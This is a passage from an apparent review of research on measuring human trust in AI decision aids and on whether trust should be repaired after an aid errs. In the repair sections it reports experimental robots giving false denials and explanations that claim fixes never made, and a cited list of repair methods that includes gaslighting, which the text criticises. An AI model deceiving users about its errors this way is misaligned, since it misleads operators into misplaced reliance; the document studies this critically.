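What operators say about an aid often differs from what they do with its advice, and researchers disagree about which to measure. Most ask operators how much they trust the aid. Others count how often operators accept good advice and refuse bad advice. A more recent proposal is that neither approach works when a decision has no known right answer, and that researchers should look at how people reach the decision.

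### Asking people how much they trust an aid

If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See hold, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people how much they trust the AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. They add that a study that records only behaviour hasn't measured trust.

The most popular questionnaire was published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000 for automation in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust (such as "I am confident in the system") and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the ratings of the five negative statements and average all twelve into one score, which makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues had reason to think so, because the two sets of ratings had a correlation of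 about −0.95 in their data.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. A single underlying attitude did a poor job of explaining how the twelve ratings varied together. Two attitudes, trust and distrust, explained this better, although one of the usual measures of fit still missed its target. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, and pleasant feelings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

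Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. A combined score can mislead because people with very different views of a program can score almost the same. A radiologist who knows nothing about the program and answers 4 to every item scores 4. Another, who has strong reasons both to trust and to distrust it and answers 6 to every item, scores 4.3 once the negative items are reversed.

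It is less clear whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. All five distrust statements are worded negatively, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to negative wording whatever their attitude. Their example of someone with high trust and high distrust is a person who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. Her trust is functionally specific, so separate questions about poems and references would describe it better than two scores for the whole chatbot.

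The questionnaire separated the good systems from the bad ones: trust averaged 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the one that called the sky brown. But operators more often have to distinguish an aid that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 80 percent, and the study doesn't show whether the questionnaire would detect that difference.

Reviews suggest that many studies use trust questionnaires carelessly. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues (2021) that more than half of publications changed the wording of a validated questionnaire, and add that researchers rarely check the effects of these changes. Some questionnaires also measure how capable or well-intentioned people think an aid is, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust, so the confusion of definitions that Lee and See tried to clear up persists.

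Studies of calibration have a similar problem. A 2023 survey by Wischnewski and colleagues distinguishes the trust people report from the trust they show in their behaviour. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. The works they cite for this include *Twenty-four years of empirical research on trust in AI*, a review that Benk led. A study that measures trust by how often people agree with an aid can't show how trust affects agreement.

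Even a good questionnaire predicts behaviour only loosely. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who said they relied more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so a low reliance score may come from an operator who is checking the advice properly.

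### Two rates of reliance

The alternative is to watch what operators do with advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have the operator answer a question alone, see the aid's answer, and then answer again. From this they calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the operator switched to the right answer, out of all those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
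- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which she kept her right answer, out of all those where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose operators D and E each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and give the same first answers. Both keep their answer when the aid agrees. When the aid disagrees, D tries to work out which answer is right, and E chooses between them effectively at random.

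| First answer | Advice | Cases | D right at the end | E right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 895 | 875 |

D corrects 60 of her 100 wrong answers when the advice is good, so her relative AI reliance is 0.60. She keeps 35 of her 50 right answers when the advice is bad, so her relative self-reliance is 0.70. Both of E's rates are 0.50.

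A researcher who measured only agreement would see no difference between the two operators. Each operator's final answer matches the aid's in 925 cases, or 92.5 percent. In 850 of those, she had given the same answer before seeing the advice, so her agreement is no evidence of how she uses it. In the other 75, she first disagreed and then switched to the aid's answer, and D was much better at choosing when to switch.

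D still does slightly worse than the aid alone, which would get 900 cases right. D gains 35 cases by resisting bad advice but loses 40 by refusing good advice. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the aid together do better than either would alone, so D's reliance isn't appropriate by their definition.

In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a borderline statistically significant result. Relative self-reliance didn't change significantly. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

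Participants who trusted the aid more tended to accept more of both its good and its bad advice. This makes it hard to judge reliance from a trust score, because a rise in the score could mean better or worse decisions, depending on how often the aid is wrong.

Combining the two kinds of case into one reliance score can hide the same problem, because if an aid is usually right, people can raise the score just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

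Researchers haven't agreed on the rates either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance by whether people's final decisions accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, ignoring their first answers. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the technology dominated the person's judgement for better or worse. A table in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how the terms differ. When an operator drops a wrong answer for the aid's right one, it is called "appropriate reliance" in the first approach, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

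Measures of over-reliance differ in their results as well as their names. D abandoned 15 right answers for wrong advice. That is 30 percent of the 50 cases where this could happen, but only 10 percent of her 150 disagreements with the aid. The formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list uses all 150 disagreements as the denominator. A researcher who ignored her first answers would report 65 percent, because D ended up agreeing with 65 of the aid's 100 wrong recommendations. Reported rates of over-reliance therefore can't be compared between studies without checking the formula.

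Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to a first answer may be less open to advice, which could explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Asking for a first answer also differs from ordinary work if a radiologist normally sees the program's marks as soon as she opens the image.

### Relying too little and relying at the wrong times

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against grading reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be correct, because an operator can have good reason to follow advice that proves wrong. It instead judges the operator against what an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information, and separates two ways of falling short of that standard.

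They define an operator's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the aid. For D and E this is 75 out of 150, or 50 percent. To see whether that is too low, suppose 100 of the disagreements concern clear images, on which the aid is right 80 times, and 50 concern blurred images, on which it is right only 20 times. Both operators can see which images are blurred. Guo and colleagues would then calculate three scores:

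1. The **baseline** is the best result from always following the same party. Always following the aid gets 900 cases right.
2. The **benchmark** is the best result from using all the information. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on clear images and herself on blurred ones, and get 800 + 80 + 30 = 910 right.
3. The **benchmark at the operator's own reliance level** is the best result for someone who follows the aid in exactly 75 disagreements. She should use them all on clear images, which gets 895 right on average.

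D scores 895. She loses 15 cases by relying on the aid too little, but given how often she follows it, she picks the best cases in which to do so. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. E has the same reliance loss and loses another 20 cases by following the aid at the wrong times, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 10 cases, so that they can compare experiments. Persuading E to trust the aid more would address only her reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

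The example also shows that higher relative self-reliance isn't always better. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on every clear image, including the 20 where it is wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 30 out of 50, or 0.60, while D's is 0.70. D resists more bad advice than the ideal decision-maker, but only because D also resists too much good advice.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, and it changed their interpretation of the results. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging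 which of the AI's answers to accept, so a general warning to be more sceptical would have helped little.

The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, also used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

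In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's immediately. This supports the worry that asking people for a first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues' rates require, changes the behaviour the rates measure.

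The method's main weakness is the benchmark. To calculate it, a researcher has to know how often the aid and the person are each right on similar cases. That is easy with two kinds of image. When every case is a different text, hardly any are alike, and an estimate from the experiment's own data can give the ideal decision-maker knowledge that nobody could have had, which would exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used such an estimate for their main results but reached the same conclusions with a more conservative one that groups similar cases.

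The framework also assumes a choice between two answers. It doesn't cover an operator who estimates a house price at $300,000, sees the aid's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $340,000. Discrimination loss can arise because the operator misjudged the aid or because she misjudged herself, and the method doesn't separate these causes.

### Lawyers' duties

Courts have begun to require something like appropriate reliance, which makes legal work a useful test of these measures. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts. A model rule that judges there may adopt directs people who use AI to understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to review their filings carefully. Under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion, the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task.

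Williams translates these duties into Lee and See's terms. Understanding a tool's limits is calibration. Checking in proportion to the tool and the task is functional specificity, because it requires knowing where the tool is strong and weak. Deciding whether to use the output after reviewing it is the reliance decision. The documents that impose the duties don't mention trust, which Williams finds understandable, since the law regulates conduct, such as whether a lawyer checked her citations, and not attitudes.

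The translation works well for the first duty but less well for the second, because functional specificity covers only the tool's capability. How much a lawyer should check depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. A tool may be equally accurate on an internal memo and a court brief, but the brief deserves more checking.

A lawyer who wants to meet these duties also lacks the figures she would need. Williams mentions research in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. But such studies cover particular tools at a single time, and don't grade how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would notice them. A lawyer may have used a tool successfully to summarise short documents and then ask it to draft arguments from long ones, with no evidence of how well it does that.

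Some errors also can't be found by reviewing the output. A lawyer can catch a nonexistent case by looking up the citation, but she can discover that the draft omits a controlling precedent only by redoing the research. The two rates would be hard to calculate here, because a lawyer who asks for a draft has usually not written one first, and a draft with nine sound arguments and one missing precedent is neither correct nor incorrect advice.

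What counts as correct is often disputed too. Williams notes that it can depend on the jurisdiction, the existing doctrine and the lawyer's strategy. The proposed solution is to let different legal communities maintain their own reference answers. A specialist group could then measure reliance against its own standard, but two groups could grade the same lawyer differently.

### Judging how people decide

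Benk and Sokol think problems like these are a reason to stop treating calibration as the general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in an unfamiliar trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

She trusted the tool on a question it answered correctly, so her reliance was appropriate by the usual measures. But the length of the path was only part of her problem, and she might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

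Benk and Sokol argue that calibration depends on three assumptions that fail in such cases. The first is that somebody can say whether the advice was correct. The second is that the standard for judging it is stable, although an AI can change what its user wants. (Someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer may come away caring more about salary.) The third is that the goals and options are already settled, so the user only has to decide whether to accept the advice.

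These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call a small world, where the possible states and their consequences are known, as in a game of chance. In a large world, people don't know all the possibilities and may not be able to find out. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of maximising expected utility, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to a large world. Benk and Sokol use this distinction in their reply to Guo and colleagues. They accept that the method works when the decision problem is settled, but say it doesn't work otherwise, because it needs known payoffs and an optimal benchmark.

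They propose that researchers study three levels of a decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as which path to take. The next is the choice of strategy, where following an AI is one option among several. The highest is the structure of the decision, meaning its goals, alternatives and criteria. AI could help at each level, for instance by asking the hiker whether she cares more about speed or shelter.

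The hiking example is a weaker objection to calibration than it appears. The tool was reliable about distance, but nobody had shown that it was reliable about safety. If the hiker took "shorter" to mean "safer", her trust lacked functional specificity, or in Jacovi and colleagues' terms, she trusted the tool to meet a contract that it had never met. Benk and Sokol also call the question of which path will avoid a head injury ill-specified or unanswerable. That is true of a single hike, but a mountain rescue service could count injuries on each path in wet weather, and a tool could then give well-calibrated estimates of the risk, as forecasters do for rain.

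Calibration doesn't determine how much risk the hiker should accept for an earlier arrival, or show that she should have considered waiting. Benk and Sokol are right about this. The difficulty is greater for advice about how to live. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and studies how people choose between AI advisers that agree with them about what to do or about the reasons. Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' rates is defined for a question with no single correct answer, because a person's first answer can't be classed as right or wrong.

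Lee has moved partly in this direction. In *Trusting Automation* (2023), Erin Chiou and Lee argue that research on calibration has neglected the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as wider outcomes such as cooperation and resilience. Unlike Benk and Sokol, they still focus on trust, but they no longer treat a calibrated level of it as the goal. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person.

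The obvious objection to judging the process is that people care about results. Benk and Sokol admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision successful after her injury, however well she had made it. They also give no scale for scoring a process and report no experiment in which judges agreed on what makes a process good.

Williams's study suggests a further danger, which is that an institution that adopted Benk and Sokol's view would be under pressure to turn it into a checklist, though they have something more thoughtful in mind. Courts and bar associations that can't find evidence about AI tools have instead asked for procedures that are easy to audit, such as training, checklists and signed statements that a review took place. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm had a written policy requiring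 lawyers to verify AI output.

Even in a small world, where a question such as a ship's position has a correct answer, examining the decision process can reveal flaws that don't show up in outcomes. If the Royal Majesty's antenna cable had stayed in place, the officers would have scored perfectly on any measure of reliance for accepting the GPS positions. An inspector who watched them work could still have seen that they had no independent check on those positions.

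### Which measure suits which decision

A questionnaire is the right tool for finding out why operators avoid an aid or feel uneasy about it, since behaviour alone doesn't reveal their reasons. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists use a program well should count their decisions, because it has many similar cases and later tests show who was right in most of them. Schemmer and colleagues' rates are enough to show what kind of mistake the radiologists make. Guo and colleagues' method shows which kind lowers their performance the most, if the hospital has enough data to estimate a benchmark.

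Where goals are in dispute or no answer will ever turn out to be correct, only the decision process can be judged. Most professional work mixes such questions with ones that have a correct answer. A doctor reading a mammogram can be right or wrong about a tumour, but whether a frail patient of 85 should have surgery depends on what she wants from her remaining years. Lawyers can check whether a citation is real, but they have to use judgement to assess the strength of an argument. It therefore makes little sense to sort whole professions into small and large worlds, as Benk and Sokol nearly do when they list medical diagnosis among the fields into which researchers have stretched calibration.

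Researchers could test part of this dispute by giving operators a reliable aid for several weeks and recording their trust ratings, their two rates of reliance and how they worked, including how often they consulted an independent source. They would then make the aid worse without announcing it, as in the test for warranted trust, and see which of the earlier records best predicted who noticed. If the reliance rates did, there would be little reason to study the process in decisions with known answers. If the records of how people worked did, researchers should collect them even for mammograms. Trust ratings would be worth keeping if adding them to the other two measures improved the prediction.

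No such test is possible for decisions without a correct answer. The first step for these is to check whether experienced judges who don't know how a decision turned out agree on how well it was made. If two mountain guides read the same account of the hiker's reasoning and one praised it while the other condemned it, a score for the process would depend mostly on which guide gave it.

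## Whether trust should be repaired after an error

Operators usually trust a decision aid less after seeing it make a mistake. Many researchers treat this loss of trust as damage and look for ways the machine could undo it, which they call trust repair. But a mistake is also evidence about the aid's reliability, so at least some of the loss may be justified.

The usual definitions of trust repair leave open whether trust should be repaired, because they apply whether or not the earlier level of trust was right. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, use a definition from a 2018 paper by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, in which trust repair is something an autonomous system does to raise a person's trust after lowering it. For trust between people, Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, count any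 rise above the level just after the offence as repair, and a return to the level before it as complete repair.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists four strategies for repairing trust. An apology expresses remorse or regret. A denial rejects the blame and often passes it to someone else. An explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise states an intention to do better. Real messages often combine these strategies. According to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, an apology can include an explanation and a promise as well as regret, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right and a request for forgiveness.

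In a later experiment, Esterwood and Robert (2023, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*) had 400 people work online in a simulated warehouse, most of them with a robot that picked the wrong box three times out of ten. One group then got an apology ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), another got a denial saying that the box had been correct and something else must have gone wrong, and a third got a promise that the robot would do better next time. The researchers had set the errors in advance at the third, sixth and ninth boxes, so the denial was false and the promise did not affect later errors. How well apologies and denials repaired trust depended partly on how much of a mind participants thought the robot had.

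Pak and Rovira treat all such messages as attempts at persuasion. If a message gives substantial information about the error, and the operator has the time and motivation to think it through, they expect the change in trust to last. If it only appeals to the operator's feelings, they expect a brief effect that weakens with repetition. Operators can sometimes supply the information themselves. For example, when a self-driving car swerves and apologises without explaining why, a passenger who saw the pothole already knows the reason. The theory predicts which messages will change people's trust, but it doesn't address whether their trust ought to change.

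### Competence and integrity

Research on people distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. *Promises and Lies* (2014) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. They trusted her more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was a breach of integrity.

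A plausible reason is that competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage to trust, while admitting to a single dishonest act suggests there may be others. The experiment shows which answer wins trust, but not which one a manager should believe.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports that explaining an error restored every aspect of a partner's perceived trustworthiness, but explaining a deliberate choice restored only perceived ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a person or a robot. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after both kinds of failure.

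A mammogram program that misses a tumour has failed in competence. On the sceptics' view, only its makers can fail in integrity or apologise.

### The case for repair, and for dampening

De Visser, Pak and Shaw argued in 2018 that people's interactions with autonomous systems were becoming more like relationships than tool use, so designers should give these systems the human ability to build and repair trust. A practical worry behind this is that people who stop using a machine after early errors never see it improve. Esterwood and Robert note that such errors often lead people to reject a machine altogether, even though some machines can now learn from their mistakes.

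de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, connect repair to calibration. They reserve repair for trust that is too low and add a companion, trust dampening, for trust that is too high. A system can dampen trust by warning that it may do badly in the present conditions, showing what its failures look like, or asking for help. Dampening is appropriate after a lucky guess, for example, or after a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ideally the system foresees the failure and lowers expectations beforehand, though if it warns too often and nothing goes wrong, people may come to trust it too little.

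This is a much better aim than raising trust after every error, but the methods are less reassuring. De Visser and colleagues' list of repair methods includes blaming someone else, playing down the error, and "gas-lighting" (stating that no error occurred). They say their model assumes sincere and benevolent partners, but it is hard to see how a sincere partner could use that last method.

Their theory also includes "relationship equity", goodwill that builds up over many interactions and helps a relationship withstand a failure. The closest equivalent for a decision aid is its record, and a long record justifies a calmer reaction to one mistake.

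### How far trust should fall

Suppose an operator has seen an aid succeed 8 times and fail twice, and she expects it to be right as often as it has been so far, or 80 percent of the time. After one more error, the aid has been right 8 times out of 11, so her trust should fall to about 73 percent. Four successes would then bring the record to 12 out of 15, which is 80 percent again.

An aid that is right 80 percent of the time averages four successes for every error. Well-calibrated trust in it therefore falls after each error and recovers with later successes, without any apology, and that trust stays level over the long run. If the operator is right 70 percent of the time on her own, she should keep following the aid even when her trust is at its lowest.

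How much an error lowers an operator's expectation of an aid depends on how many of its results she has seen. After 80 successes and 20 failures, one more error lowers the success rate she expects only from 80 to about 79 percent. A large drop in trust after a new aid's first mistake does not prove that people have overreacted, because they had little other evidence.

The calculation assumes that the aid hasn't changed. After a software update, the old record is weaker evidence of the aid's current accuracy, so a new error deserves more weight. The calculation also treats all errors alike. A missed tumour is more shocking than a false alarm and may show the operator how much harm an error can do, but it still counts as only one error when estimating how often the aid is wrong.

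### Repeated errors and broken promises

The best-known result on repeated errors comes from Esterwood and Robert's experiment with 240 people, described in the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023). A robot co-worker made mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these strategies had fully restored how trustworthy participants found the robot.

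The researchers regard this as a limit on repair, and they worry that people will work around a robot that could have improved. But it may also show that participants noticed how often the robot was wrong. In the 400-person warehouse study, the robot was right 70 percent of the time, so anyone who first expected it to be right nearly every time shouldn't have returned to that level of trust, whatever the robot said.

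Repair also seems to have little effect in general. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, which compared repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations did best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

A promise to improve can backfire if the aid fails again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites two experiments that seem to conflict. In one, by Karli and colleagues, a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. Both results make sense if a promise raises expectations and people then judge the next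 failure against them. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time will almost certainly soon break a promise not to err again, because it has only about an 11 percent chance of getting the next ten cases all right.

In Tabatabaei and colleagues' own experiment, 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in three of them. After a failure, the robot either carried on without acknowledging it, apologised vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or said what had gone wrong. In the last case, it also corrected the mistake if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after a faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure.

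When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged the error. The specific explanation was not better than the vague apology by a statistically significant margin. When the robot had merely frozen for 15 seconds, acknowledging it made no significant difference. Trust also did not differ significantly between cases where the robot repeated one kind of failure and cases where it made three different kinds, although a repeated failure is easier to anticipate.

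Part of the gain in trust from acknowledgement was probably deserved. A robot that detects that it has missed a step is more useful than one that carries on with an empty gripper, and even the vague apology gave participants a reason to check. A decision aid that flags its own doubtful answers after giving them would earn some trust in the same way.

### A sad face and a false explanation

In other experiments, the robot's message was unrelated to how well it would do next. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and reported how many were left in another. In each task the robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each step.

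| | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Reporting the count | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Between the last two ratings, the robot did nothing except look sad and apologise. Ratings of its warmth recovered strongly, and in the fetching task they ended up higher than before the experiment began. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is sensible because an apology may show good manners but doesn't show that the robot has become more competent. But the experiment had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have come from the passage of time or from participants being asked again.

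In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) looked at what people did as well as what they said. Participants in an online game decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine in a hospital on its own or steer it themselves. Each decision involved a different robot with a 75 percent chance of success. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers used the choices of 16 people to estimate how likely each event was to move a person between high and low trust.

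| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Of the robot's responses to its failures, denial was best at keeping trust high and the long explanation was best at restoring it. A single success restored trust about twice as often as the long explanation did. These are rough estimates from a few people, and there was no condition in which the robot failed and said nothing.

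The scoring rules show what the trust was worth. A robot's successful delivery earned 50 points and a failed one cost 100, so sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). Steering it by hand always earned 30. The robots would have had to succeed about 87 percent of the time to be worth sending. Participants had been told to maximise their score, but when their trust was high they sent the robot on nearly every delivery. By the game's own rules, a denial that kept their trust high kept them losing points. (Steering took some effort, which the points didn't count.)

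The long explanations were no more honest. One blamed a smudged camera and said a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again", but failures continued at the same rate. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, and the same advice should apply to an explanation that claims a repair nobody has made.

### An explanation that was true

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a robot's refusal to help, which puts its integrity in question more than its competence. In a computer game, 38 players fought fires with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a fire that needed both of them. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others got the message that the robot first had to help someone out of the building, which was true in the game.

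Without the explanation, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale and recovered to 6.21 by the end. With the explanation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89. The explanation reduced the initial drop only slightly but clearly improved the recovery.

The recovery of trust looks justified in this case. Players who read "I'm busy" could reasonably wonder whether the robot was on their side. The explanation removed that mistaken suspicion, and the robot's later behaviour gave no reason to revive it. The study was small, and few decision aids refuse to help because someone else is in danger. But aids do sometimes decline to answer, and an operator who learns that an image was too blurred to assess has less reason to think the aid is broken.

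### Chatbots and decision aids

Most of this evidence concerns robots, whose failures people can see at once. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots built on language models. Users broadly preferred explanatory apologies, but they disagreed about which kind was appropriate when the error was a hallucination, a false statement the model had made up. The study had no version without an apology, and a preference for one apology over another doesn't show that either restored trust.

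The closest evidence on decision aids is still from Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that students trusted an aid more after an explanation of its errors, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust. An explanation can therefore mislead, just like an apology, and a language model's explanation of its own mistake may be no more reliable than the original answer.

New studies still focus on how to win trust back. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to give 160 people either an ordinary or a humorous apology after a minor or a serious robot error. They have no results yet. Every participant will get an apology, so the study could show whether a humorous apology works better than an ordinary one, but not whether either works better than no apology.

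### When repair is justified

The main objection to repair is that an apology raises trust without making the aid more reliable. The added trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, since the apology would raise trust just as much if the aid had got worse.

Sharma and colleagues' complete repair would do the most harm if it were applied after every error, because it would lead operators to overtrust the aid. Suppose the operator who has seen 8 successes and 2 failures receives an apology after each new error that restores her trust completely, as if the error had never happened. Over the next 50 cases, the aid is right 40 times and wrong 10 times. She has now counted 48 successes and 2 failures, so she expects the aid to be right 96 percent of the time, although it has been right only 80 percent of the time. If she is right 85 percent of the time on her own, she will be following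 an aid that is less accurate than she is.

Defenders of repair can reply that one vivid error may lower people's trust far more than it should. De Visser and colleagues cite evidence that people may punish machines more harshly than they punish other people, and students in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them err.

Suppose the operator counts each error as if it were five. The first error lowers her trust from 80 percent to 53 percent (8 out of 15), and it would take 20 successes in a row to restore it. An aid that errs in one case out of five will almost never have such a run. Over time her trust will drift towards 44 percent, because every four successes come with an error that counts as five. She will give up on an aid that is better than she is, and anything that raised her trust to 80 percent would improve her decisions.

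Repair can restore calibration, though the trust it restores may still be unwarranted. But an apology doesn't reliably raise trust to the right level. It raises the trust of operators who overreacted to the error, and also of those who adjusted correctly or too little. To know who needs repair, someone would first have to measure how much each operator trusts the aid and compare that with the aid's actual reliability, which experiments on repair seldom do.

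An explanation can do better if it tells the operator when the error is likely to happen again. Suppose all three failures in her 11 cases were on dense tissue, where the aid was right in one case out of four, and it was right in all seven other cases. Once she knows that dense tissue causes the errors, she has reason to trust the aid less than 73 percent on dense tissue and more on other cases, although so few cases don't justify certainty about either. Her trust now has more functional specificity, meaning that it varies with the kind of case, but its average level may not have changed. Researchers who measured only her overall trust in the aid would then conclude that the explanation had failed.

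The explanation has to be true, and the operator has to be able to recognise the condition it describes. "I had a power problem" meets neither requirement if nobody can tell when the next one is coming. An explanation that cites dense tissue meets the second requirement because a radiologist can see whether tissue is dense.

Other responses change how reliable the aid is or how much harm its errors do. If the company corrects the fault and tests the correction, the operator has a reason to trust the aid more before she has seen any new successes. Compensation is a less obvious example. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to repair trust after repeated violations. It doesn't make the next error less likely, but it reduces the loss to the person who suffers it. That is a fair reason to be more willing to take the risk, though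 compensation wouldn't help much with a missed tumour.

After a decision aid makes an error, the most useful message is usually its record, broken down by kind of case. The mammogram program, for example, finds 95 percent of cancers in fatty tissue and 70 percent in dense tissue. After it misses a tumour in dense tissue, one radiologist expects it to find only 60 percent of cancers of any kind, while her colleague still expects 90 percent. Showing them the two figures would raise the first radiologist's trust for both kinds of tissue. It would raise her colleague's trust slightly for fatty tissue and lower it by 20 points for dense tissue. The same message can therefore correct both too little trust and too much, and nobody has to work out beforehand which correction each radiologist needs.

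The program can't send that message at the moment of the error because it hasn't detected the miss. Another hospital may find the tumour a year later. The people who keep the records are then responsible for telling both radiologists, including the one who never lost any trust because she never heard about the miss.

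## Why there are no common criteria for trustworthiness

To calibrate her trust, an operator needs something to compare it with, such as the mammogram program's record. Governments and standards bodies have tried to set a standard for AI in general by listing the qualities a trustworthy system should have. Their lists overlap a good deal but still differ, and an operator cannot use any of them to determine how far to trust a particular program.

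### Three lists

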